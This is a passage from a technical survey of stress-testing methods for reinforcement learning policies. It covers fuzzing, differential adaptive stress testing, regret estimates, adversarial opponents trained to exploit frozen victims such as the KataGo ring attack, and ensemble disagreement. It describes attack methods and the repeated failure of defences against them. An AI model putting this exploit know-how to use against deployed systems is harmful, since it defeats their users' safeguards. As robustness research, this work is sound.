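Fuzzing, a common way to test software, runs a program on random inputs, then keeps the interesting ones and modifies them. MDPFuzz applies this to policies. It keeps a pool of starting situations and more often picks those where a small change greatly alters the reward. It modifies the chosen situation and runs the policy from there. If the policy fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. Otherwise, it adds the modified situation to the pool if the reward fell or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states. The check for unfamiliar states is called coverage guidance.

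The original MDPFuzz study reported that coverage guidance helped find more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the code stored the state at the end of an episode instead of the start, so later tests could begin with the task already failed or finished.

They rewrote the program and compared MDPFuzz, the same fuzzer without coverage guidance, and random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method on each task. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six tasks and about the same number in the seventh, landing a spacecraft. But the fuzzer without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 175% more in an aircraft collision avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. Coverage guidance, which checks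 for unfamiliar states, also more than doubled the running time in every task except driving.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, in which random testing found its first failure sooner than MDPFuzz did in the pole task and after a similar number of tests in two others. But Mazouni and colleagues counted all the failures in 5,000 tests, whereas Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure. Once a fuzzer has found a failure, it can find many more by making small changes to it, but until then it has no failure to build on.

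Rare failures may also be harder for fuzzers to find. The fuzzers did no better than random testing on the spacecraft task, which had the rarest failures in the replication, at about 0.5% of situations. Mazouni and colleagues had expected the fuzzers to do better there because the failures were clustered.

A test method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In the driving simulator, random testing found a wide variety of failures, while the fuzzers mostly found failures from a few groups.

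### Whether one policy's failures defeat another

Once a search has found situations in which one policy fails, the tester can run the other policies in the same situations. Suppose the search finds 100 situations in which policy 1 fails, and policy 2 ordinarily fails 1% of the time. If policy 2 fails in 90 of the 100, the two policies probably share a weakness. If it fails in only one or two, the weakness is probably specific to policy 1.

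Testing policy 2 on situations where a search found that policy 1 failed is biased towards finding differences, because the search selected for policy 1's failures, and some of those may have been bad luck. The tester should therefore rerun policy 1 on the same situations, then repeat the comparison with situations that a search of equal length found for policy 2.

Lin and colleagues found signs that policies trained in different ways often fail in similar places. They trained agents with three algorithms in each of three environments and ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent. In each environment, the agents' failures clustered in the regions the testers had expected to be difficult, with isolated failures elsewhere.

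If this pattern holds more widely, starting with the hardest settings will mostly reveal weaknesses that policies share. The isolated failures may be more likely to differ between training runs, but confirming this would require plots with several seeds per algorithm.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues also search for the situations in which an agent performs worst, because a high average score can hide failures to generalize. Searching for one policy's worst case reveals a difference between policies only if the others perform well in that situation.

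### Searching directly for differences

Aviation researchers have used the third objective to compare TCAS, a collision avoidance system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft, with ACAS X, a newer system developed to replace it.

Their method builds on adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulation for sequences of chance events that lead to failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches further. On a prototype collision avoidance system, this search was significantly better than random sampling at finding near mid-air collisions, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. The search doesn't need access to the internal state of the system under test.

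In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues extend adaptive stress testing to two simulators, one for each system. The algorithm searches both at once to maximise the difference between their outcomes. They used it to compare a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS and give examples of the encounters it found. These examples show where the systems differ, but not which is safer overall, because the search selects unusual encounters.

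Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) recommend the method for regression testing, in which developers check whether a new version of a system is worse in some respect. After retraining a policy, a developer can maximise J(old policy,θ) − J(new policy,θ). Leaving out the absolute value restricts the search to situations where the new policy does worse.

The search can compare two policies trained from different seeds instead of the two aircraft systems. Running both policies in the same situation with the same random numbers reduces the effect of luck on the gap between them. The tester should keep many situations with large gaps, not only the one with the largest, since the policies may differ in more than one way.

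### Estimating regret

To calculate regret exactly, the tester has to know the best possible return, which is rarely available outside small environments. But any policy that does well in a situation gives a lower bound on it. With several training runs, the tester can estimate the regret of policy i as the highest return any of them gets, minus the return of policy i:

estimated regret = maxⱼ J(πⱼ,θ) − J(πᵢ,θ)

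Apart from measurement noise, this estimate cannot exceed the true regret, but it can be zero even when the true regret is high if all the policies share a fault. The CoinRun agents generally ignored a moved coin, so comparing them with each other would reveal little of their regret. In that case, the tester needs an outside reference, such as a program that finds the shortest path to the coin.

Regret is well suited to finding goal misgeneralization. In the maze game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse that always goes to the top left corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is far away. Searching for high regret therefore favours levels that distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, even if ordinary sampling rarely produces them. Searching for low returns could instead pick a maze in which the cheese is hard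 to reach.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the same idea to training, where they try to minimise the policy's maximum regret. Like testing on held-out levels, a search can't find the fault if θ describes only the walls and the cheese is always in the corner.

### Unsolvable and unrealistic situations

A policy's failure is not a fault to correct if no policy could have handled the situation. Lin and colleagues therefore checked that the hardest situations in their tests were solvable. For the three environments whose starting ranges they had changed, they also published agents that can solve these situations. The largest-gap objective also helps, because a situation in which one policy succeeds and another fails is clearly solvable.

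A solvable situation may still be too unlikely to matter. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failures, because nobody can eliminate every failure in applications such as autonomous driving. A developer would normally fix a failure that occurs once in 10,000 journeys before one that occurs once in 10 million.

Uesato and colleagues avoid unrealistic situations by drawing every test from the distribution the agent trained on. This makes sense for estimating the failure rate under that distribution, but it is too restrictive for finding differences that appear when conditions change. For example, if training never included ice, the policies would never be tested on it.

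A tester looking for hidden differences should restrict θ to values that could plausibly occur in use, whether or not they occurred in training. For a robot arm, this might mean allowing any load up to its rated limit but excluding objects that overlap or joints that bend the wrong way. When the conditions of use are uncertain, the tester can search several ranges, from narrow to wide, and report the largest gap between policies found in each.

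## Training opponents against a fixed policy

The searches described so far choose a situation before the episode begins, so the tester cannot adjust it in response to the policy's actions. If the environment contains other agents, a tester can freeze the policy under test, called the victim, so that it stops learning, and then train one of the other agents to make the victim fail. Researchers call this opponent an adversarial policy.

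Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method for two-player games. The next state depends on both players' actions. Once the victim is frozen, its choices are just another part of how the environment responds, so training the opponent becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. At each step t:

1. The opponent picks an action, and the victim draws its own from its fixed policy.
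2. The environment moves to a new state that depends on both actions.
3. The opponent receives a reward Rₜ.

The opponent learns to maximise the expected discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗRₜ, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Gleave and colleagues gave the opponent a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training the opponent requires access to the victim's actions but not its network weights.

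Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning policies altered the victim's inputs directly, for example by adding faint noise to an image. An adversarial policy can affect what the victim observes only by acting in the environment, just as a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't change single pixels in its camera image. Defences against altered inputs may not help against adversarial policies. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the scores of victims with CAMP, one such defence, still fell from 0.82 to 0.44 when they faced adversarial policies.

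### Simulated robot contests

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained and released. These policies had learned by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. The contests included a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. For each victim policy, Gleave and colleagues trained five opponents with different seeds and kept the best. Training each opponent took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

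In the running game, the ordinary blocker won 47% of the time and the trained opponent won 86%. The trained opponent never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check whether the runner was simply confused by an unfamiliar opponent, Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the time in the running and sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to win there, but they won 30% to 50% of the time in the shootout.

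Another control replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Receives a fixed value instead | 78% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the opponent trained to defeat it. That opponent had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by blocking it.

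A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the opponents learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. They won 88%, 62% and 45% of the time against three victims trained with different seeds. With 1,000 games per victim, chance explains very little of the difference. But Gleave and colleagues did not first match the victims for ordinary strength. Each victim also faced an opponent trained specifically against it, so a low figure could mean either that the victim was more robust or that its opponent's training was less successful. For the second and third victims, some ordinary opponents won more often than the one trained against that victim.

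### KataGo

The simulated robots were not expert players, and their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more territory. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above about 128 visits.

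Their opponents also search ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. This requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

The first opponent used 0.13% as much computation in training as KataGo did, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

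They repeated the training against the version with the rule and got an opponent with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This opponent won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo.

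Both opponents beat KataGo, which beats strong humans, but they lose to human amateurs. The opponents must therefore be exploiting particular weaknesses in KataGo rather than playing well in general.

### Whether defences held

Training a victim against a known opponent usually makes it better at resisting that opponent. In the running game, this training cut the opponent's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent against the improved runner, the new opponent won at least as often as the first originally had, this time by tripping the runner.

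Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern with three defences for Go programs:

- **Added positions:** KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings.
- **Repeated rounds:** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
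- **A different network:** They trained a new program using a vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional one in KataGo.

The last column of the table compares the computation used to train the opponent with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Opponent's strategy | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
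| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift strategy, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The 467% in the last row includes the computation used to train the original ring opponent. Adapting that opponent to the new program took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 days to train the program.

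The defences made attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more. But nine rounds of training also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the retrained victim. In those rounds, finding new opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to resist them.

Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two network types, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), is also vulnerable, though it resists ring positions better than a convolutional network does. Their own results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that the project began releasing that month.

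### A matrix of opponents and victims

The two versions of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked, with and without the passing rule, are almost equally strong. Without search, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it. The table shows how often each trained opponent beat each version, also without search.

| Victim | Passing opponent | Ring opponent |
|---|---|---|
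| KataGo | 99.9% | 100% |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 0% | 100% |

A tester who used only the ring opponent would find no difference between these versions, but the passing opponent separates them completely. Policies of nearly equal ordinary strength can therefore differ greatly in vulnerability. The two versions share one network and differ only in a hand-written rule, so this result doesn't show how often separate training runs differ in the same way.

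Wang and colleagues also compared two networks from different stages of KataGo's training, the later of which was stronger. An opponent trained against either network did better against that network than against the other. The two networks differed in size as well as training time, so they were not equally trained either.

To compare equally trained policies, a tester can train an opponent against each one and then play every opponent against every policy. Ten policies with five opponent seeds each require 50 training runs, or about 400 hours on four processor cores if each run takes as long as in the robot contests. In Go, training one opponent can take thousands of days on a single graphics processor.

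A policy can look more robust than it is if it is tested only against the opponent that trained on it. In the nine-round experiment, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the policies they had trained on, but the ninth-round opponent beat all of those policies, even when the policies searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had probably got stuck during training.

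A tester can also use the largest-gap objective to train a single opponent against two policies. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes an objective that rewards an opponent for the difference between two policies' returns against it. The two policies also keep learning there, so a tester would have to freeze both.

### Weaknesses shared by separately trained programs

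Wang and colleagues tested their ring opponent, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none of these games. The opponent was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves.

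People who learned the strategy did much better. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the opponent's games and then beat a top KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games without computer help. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, also reports that he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Others have used the strategy to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

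The low transfer rates therefore greatly understated how vulnerable the other programs were. The vision transformer program is even clearer evidence of this, because it learned entirely from its own games. The original ring opponent won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but after further training against the new program it won 78% at 65,536 visits. A tester should continue training the opponent against the other policies before concluding that a weakness belongs to only one.

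Like the CoinRun agents that ignored a moved coin, these programs share a fault, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed it. An adversarial policy can find the fault because it is rewarded for winning the game, not for finding differences between its victims.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore such positions. They have not tested this directly. If they are right, self-play training with more seeds would probably produce more programs with the same weakness.

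### Unlikely opponents and the worst case

A policy tested this way may never meet such an opponent in use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its 97% loss rate against a trained opponent does not show how often it loses in ordinary play. Reweighting the results to estimate that, as Uesato and colleagues did for difficult starting situations, would require knowing how often ordinary players behave like the trained opponent.

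The result does, however, give a lower bound on the worst case. If L(β) is the share of games a policy loses to opponent β, then for any opponent α that a tester has trained,

worst-case loss rate = max over β of L(β) ≥ L(α)

The bound can be far too low. At 4,096 visits, one newly trained opponent beat the victim from the nine-round defence in only 4% of games, while the ninth-round opponent won 59%. A tester who had trained only the first opponent would have greatly underestimated the victim's vulnerability. More training might have brought no improvement or a sudden one. The original ring opponent made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against a searching victim.

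The worst case matters more when someone in deployment has a reason to cause it. Competitors in financial trading, for example, may profit from another system's mistakes. They can deliberately look for a weakness, and the Go results show that people can learn one from recorded games. Where nobody has such a motive, the developer has more reason to prioritize common failures.

In tasks that require cooperation, even the best possible policy can fail if another agent sabotages it. For example, a careful driver can't always avoid someone determined to crash. Gleave and colleagues therefore studied zero-sum games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* instead allows only opponents whose behaviour is a best response to some possible partner or rival. This rules out agents that sabotage a shared task when doing so could never benefit them. It would not rule out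 the attacks on KataGo, because in a game with one winner, the opponent that beats the victim most often is a best response to that victim.

A tester can also ask whether the victim could reasonably have avoided losing. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions at any point, would not consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, since amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time. If no human comparison is available, the tester can check the matrix for another policy that regularly beats the opponent.

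## Disagreement among independently trained policies

One test is to give several policies the same observation and compare their outputs. This is quicker than training an opponent, which can take days and only works in tasks that involve another agent. It also requires no reward, no correct answer and no guess about which correlation a policy relies on, so a tester can scan many thousands of situations and pick out the ones where the policies differ.

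### Measuring disagreement in one state

The measure of disagreement depends on what the policies output. Suppose five policies observe the same state. In this made-up example, the first row applies if they choose between separate moves, the second applies if they output a steering angle, and the third applies to their estimates of future return.

| Output | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Disagreement |
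|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | left | left | left | right | right | Vote entropy 0.97 bits |
| Steering angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Variance 0.044 |
| Estimated return | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 4 | Standard deviation 2.1 |

For separate moves, each policy casts one vote. If vₐ of the M policies choose action a, then

vote entropy = −Σ (vₐ/M) log₂(vₐ/M)

It is zero when all five policies choose the same move and 2.32 bits when they choose five different ones.

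For continuous actions, the tester can compute the variance of the policies' mean actions or average the divergence over all pairs of policies, as Hussing and colleagues do. If each policy's steering varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average KL divergence over the ten pairs is about 1.4. Policy 5 alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance, so it helps to also look at the individual outputs.

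Vote entropy ignores how strongly each policy prefers its move. The entropy of the policies' averaged action probabilities takes this into account, but it can be high even when the policies agree, as Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. If all five policies go left or right with equal probability, for example, it is 1 bit. In four Atari games, the entropy of the average was about as good as guessing at telling unfamiliar states from ordinary ones. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies, which is also 1 bit in the example, gives the correct value of 0 there.

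Differences between value estimates are harder to interpret, because each training run's critic estimates the return of its own policy. On ice, one policy may recover and get a return of 8 while another slides to the wrong goal and gets 3. If their critics predict 8 and 3, both are correct, and the spread reflects a real difference in skill. The same spread could also occur if the two policies were similar but their critics were inaccurate.

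### Which states to compare

A tester can find disagreement only in the states used for the comparison, as is also true of the divergence measure of Hussing and colleagues. Off-distribution states can come from altered levels, perturbation suites, searches and other policies in the group.

Some policies also need earlier observations to act correctly, such as a policy that remembers the signal in the coloured-signal maze. The tester should therefore give every policy the same sequence of observations, not only the last one.

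The test states should also be ones that can occur in the environment. Policies given random pixels will probably disagree, but this reveals little about how they would behave in any real situation.

### Predicting falls in CoinRun

If policies disagree most where they are about to fail, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. For each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels), they trained five PPO agents with different initial weights, then tested them on new levels. They counted falling into the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

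The first attempt to prevent falls combined the five agents, either by majority vote or by averaging the network outputs that determine the action probabilities. Neither method did much better than a single agent did on average, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

Combining agents worked better in a 5 × 5 grid world with one lava cell than in CoinRun. Averaging the value estimates of nine DQN agents reduced catastrophes in the grid world. In one example, a single agent would have stepped into the lava, but the average estimate was highest for a different move. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differ because the catastrophe comes one step after the bad action in the grid world, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later.

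They then used the agents' value estimates to predict falls, with the score

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are the respective weights. For example, with α = −1 and β = 1, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a score of −3.5. The same mean with a standard deviation of 3 gives −1, which indicates more danger.

With 10 training levels and a one-step window, including σ predicted falls better than the mean alone. It helped less over a ten-step window, and even less with more training levels. The short warning time limits its use as an alarm, because an agent already in mid-air can't avoid the lava. A late warning is less of a problem in a stress test, since the tester can rewind the episode from the flagged state to find the jump that caused the fall.

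The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment shows that value spread can help predict lapses in skill, but not that it reveals a misgeneralized goal.

### Why separate policies make a poor ensemble

Bykovets and colleagues found stronger reasons for caution. They trained five PPO agents independently, combined every set of four, and compared each combination with its members acting alone. They also tested whether disagreement was higher in unfamiliar states. For the simulated robots, these states came from episodes with altered physics, such as different gravity or friction. For the Atari games, they came from recordings of human play on levels the agents had not reached.

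The last two columns show how often an unfamiliar state had a higher disagreement score than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Return, one policy | Return, four combined | Spread in values | Spread in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 445 | 436 | 34% | 64% |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 171 | 0.4 | 26% | 39% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,474 | 1,089 | 16% | 67% |
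| Space Invaders | 434 | 402 | 33% | 36% |

Each swimming policy worked well alone, but the combination barely moved. Bykovets and colleagues attribute this to each run learning from its own data, which can lead to very different behaviour. If one policy bends a joint by +0.8 and another bends it by −0.8 at the same moment, both may be swimming well, but their average is zero. By contrast, the taxi policies had all learned to copy the same actions, and their majority vote beat a randomly chosen member.

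The spread in value estimates was usually lower in unfamiliar states than in ordinary ones, possibly because critics predict small returns when an agent is doing badly, which leaves less room for them to differ. A tester who assumed that a low spread meant a familiar state would usually have been wrong.

Bykovets and colleagues gave each of these agents only a quarter of the usual interactions to keep total experience equal across methods. As a result, the walking policies scored far below the 2,959 that an ordinary agent earned with the full number of interactions. The swimming policies came close to the full-training score of 179, so insufficient training is unlikely to explain why their combination failed.

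Training the agents on a shared pool of experience kept them more alike, but those agents did badly in most tasks. Sharing experience would also reduce the differences that a stress test is meant to measure. Although an incoherent average is a fault in an ensemble, it gives testers evidence that the policies solve the task in different ways.

### Whether disagreement reveals missing data

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) tested more directly whether a gap in the training data causes disagreement. Their method trains a policy alongside five cost critics, networks that predict an action's future safety costs. During training, it discourages actions on which the critics disagree.

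The test used 15 finished policies and new sets of five critics trained on recorded episodes. One set was trained without the 20% of the data with the largest observations, measured by the overall size of the sensor readings. A control set received the same amount of data, drawn at random from all the training episodes. On separate episodes, disagreement was higher for a state from the omitted region than for another state 75.3% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the control. When the omitted region was instead chosen by a random combination of state and action features, the figures were 67.0% and 57.1%.

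Noisy training data can also make critics disagree, so Hou and colleagues added random noise to the control critics' targets. The critics with missing data still did better, by 12.6 and 11.0 percentage points. Missing data therefore raised disagreement more than this amount of noise did, although the result was inconclusive in one of the three environments.

But disagreement did not indicate how wrong the critics were. Its rank correlation with their error was −0.03, and it identified the largest tenth of errors only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All five critics learned from the same targets, so an error in a target could make all five wrong without making them disagree. Hou and colleagues warn that agreement can reflect a shared bias, that disagreement can be harmless, and that their measure does not guarantee safety.

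These critics all assessed one policy using the same recorded data, apart from random omissions for each critic. The agents that Bykovets and colleagues trained each had their own policy, data and gaps in experience, so their critics could already differ widely in ordinary states. This probably explains much of the contrast between the two results. A tester looking for gaps in one policy's experience should train several critics for that policy, but comparing actions and then following up what happens is a better way to find differences between policies.

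### Turning disagreements into video clips

A scan can produce thousands of disagreements, far too many for a person to examine. In *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022), an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS selects a few and shows them as short videos. It compares two agents, a leader and a disagreer:

1. Run the leader, and at each state ask which action the disagreer would take.
2. If the actions differ, save the state and let the disagreer act alone for h steps.
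3. Record where it goes, return to the saved state, and continue with the leader.
4. Repeat the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which states come up.
5. Rank the disagreements by importance, and show the highest-ranked clips that don't overlap too much.

The importance of a disagreement depends on where the two agents are h steps after they diverge. The algorithm rescales each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' estimates for each final state, and takes the difference between the totals. If the agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. The importance is zero if one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place.

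Amitai and Amir compared DISAGREEMENTS clips with those from HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarises each agent separately by showing the states where its choice of action matters most. They used three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. They showed 74 people clips of the agents in pairs and asked which agent was better. People who watched the DISAGREEMENTS clips chose correctly more often than those who watched the HIGHLIGHTS clips for all three pairs (p = 0.018 or lower). Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, perhaps because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

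The second study's results were less clear. Its 45 participants judged which of two driving agents prioritised a goal more, such as speed or distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents (p = 0.014). It did worse on one question about the other pair, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.187). Some of its clips showed an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made a policy trained to keep its distance look reckless. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the two methods in either study, so it was a poor guide to who had judged correctly.

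The Frogger agents differed in training time or in how well they could detect cars, and the driving agents had different rewards. The studies therefore show that people can use such clips, but not that the clips reveal the subtler differences between equally trained policies.

The ranking also depends on the agents' own value estimates. In CoinRun, the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined gave high values to positions near the end wall, and its estimates did not depend on the coin. If both agents had such critics, their estimates would count turning back for a moved coin as a mistake. When the true reward is available, a tester should use it to rank the clips.

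To apply the method to ten policies, a tester can let each policy lead in turn and query the other nine at every state. That takes ten sets of runs instead of the 90 needed to treat each ordered pair separately. With continuous actions, the outputs almost never match exactly, so the tester also needs a threshold for disagreement.

### Separating preference from ability

Two agents may disagree because one is less competent or because they pursue different outcomes. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a filter to tell these cases apart. It follows both agents for ten steps after a disagreement and counts the difference as one of preference if three conditions hold:

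- Both agents strongly favour their chosen actions, with an average confidence score above 0.8.
- Their value estimates for the starting state differ by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each agent's estimate for its own final state differs from the other's by less than 0.1.

Suppose agent A assigns a value of 0.70 to the starting state and 0.90 to its own final state, while agent B assigns 0.72 and 0.88. If both agents are confident, the filter counts this as a difference of preference. If B instead assigns only 0.50 to its final state, the filter rejects the case, since B probably handled the situation less well.

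They tested the filter on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. One policy, trained for safety, merges behind the other vehicle. For each of four weights on making progress, they trained two more policies with the same reward and training length, and a third for a tenth as long. The table shows how often the first of these policies disagreed with each of the others over 1,000 episodes, with the number that passed the filter in brackets.

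| Weight on progress | Safety policy | Same reward and training | Barely trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The first policy merged in front of the other vehicle at weights of 2 and above, and the filter found differences in preference from the safety policy only at those weights. The third column, which matters most for a stress test, shows that policies with the same reward and training length disagreed about two or three times per episode, roughly as often as a trained policy disagreed with a barely trained one. The raw number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of meaningful differences between policies.

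Policies trained on the same reward can still learn different goals, although Gajcin and colleagues expected no differences of preference in that column because their two policies shared one. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek also had the same reward, and some preferred the red line while others preferred the green. In a task like that, disagreements that pass the filter deserve a closer look, because a policy that has learned the wrong goal can still have the high confidence and highly valued outcome that the filter selects for.

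The confidence score also depends on the scale of the rewards. The filter applies the softmax function, which turns an agent's action values into shares that add up to 1, and uses the largest share as the score. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the score is 0.73, which is too low to pass. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the values to 20 and 10 and raises the score above 0.99 without changing the agent's behaviour. A tester should therefore choose the threshold separately for each task.

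### Harmless disagreement

Policies often disagree because several actions are equally good. In an empty 5 × 5 grid, there are 70 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite corner. Wherever two moves both lie on a shortest route, two policies that pick between them at random will disagree half the time, although neither choice lengthens the route.

Bykovets and colleagues describe a similar case in Ant, a simulation of a four-legged robot that starts each episode in the air. The robot's actions make little difference until it lands, yet value estimates for those states varied widely. A tester who checked the states with the widest spread first would start with some of the least important ones.

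The most direct way to check whether a disagreement matters is to run each policy's action from the same state and compare the outcomes. If the returns match and neither run breaks a safety rule, the disagreement is harmless under those conditions. The runs have to be long enough for the consequences to appear. In CoinRun, a run of one or two steps could end before a bad jump lands the agent in lava.

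Disagreements between policies that do no harm in training can still do harm in use. For example, one policy may take the upper row of a maze and another the lower, with equal returns until ice covers one of the rows. Such disagreements show which behaviour the training procedure leaves undetermined, so the tester should repeat the comparison under altered conditions before dismissing them.

### Silent agreement

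Trusting policies because they agree is also a mistake. Suppose five policies each choose wrongly between two actions in 10% of states. All five are wrong together in only 0.001% of states if their mistakes are independent, but in 10% if the mistakes have the same cause, in which case the policies never disagree. The amount of disagreement alone can't show which case applies.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the Go experiments both found faults that many separately trained policies share. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* suggests how such a fault can escape detection. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end of the level could request its next action from an expert agent whenever its action probabilities were uncertain. It rarely requested help when it reached a moved coin and did so most often at the end wall, after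 missing the coin. Requesting help at random times worked better than using this uncertainty signal.

The study then trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using levels with moved coins. One received the game image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. If several independently trained policies all fail to represent the coin, moving it can't make them disagree. The study examined only one trained agent, so it doesn't establish how often separate training runs produce the same failure.

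Adding more seeds won't expose a mistake that every run makes. A tester can add a reference policy trained in a different way, such as with coins in random places, and look for states where it acts differently from the others. It also helps to check a random sample of states where all the policies agree. If a person examines 300 of these and finds no mistake, the policies could still be wrong in up to about 1% of such states, at 95% confidence.

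## Exchanging states and partners within a population

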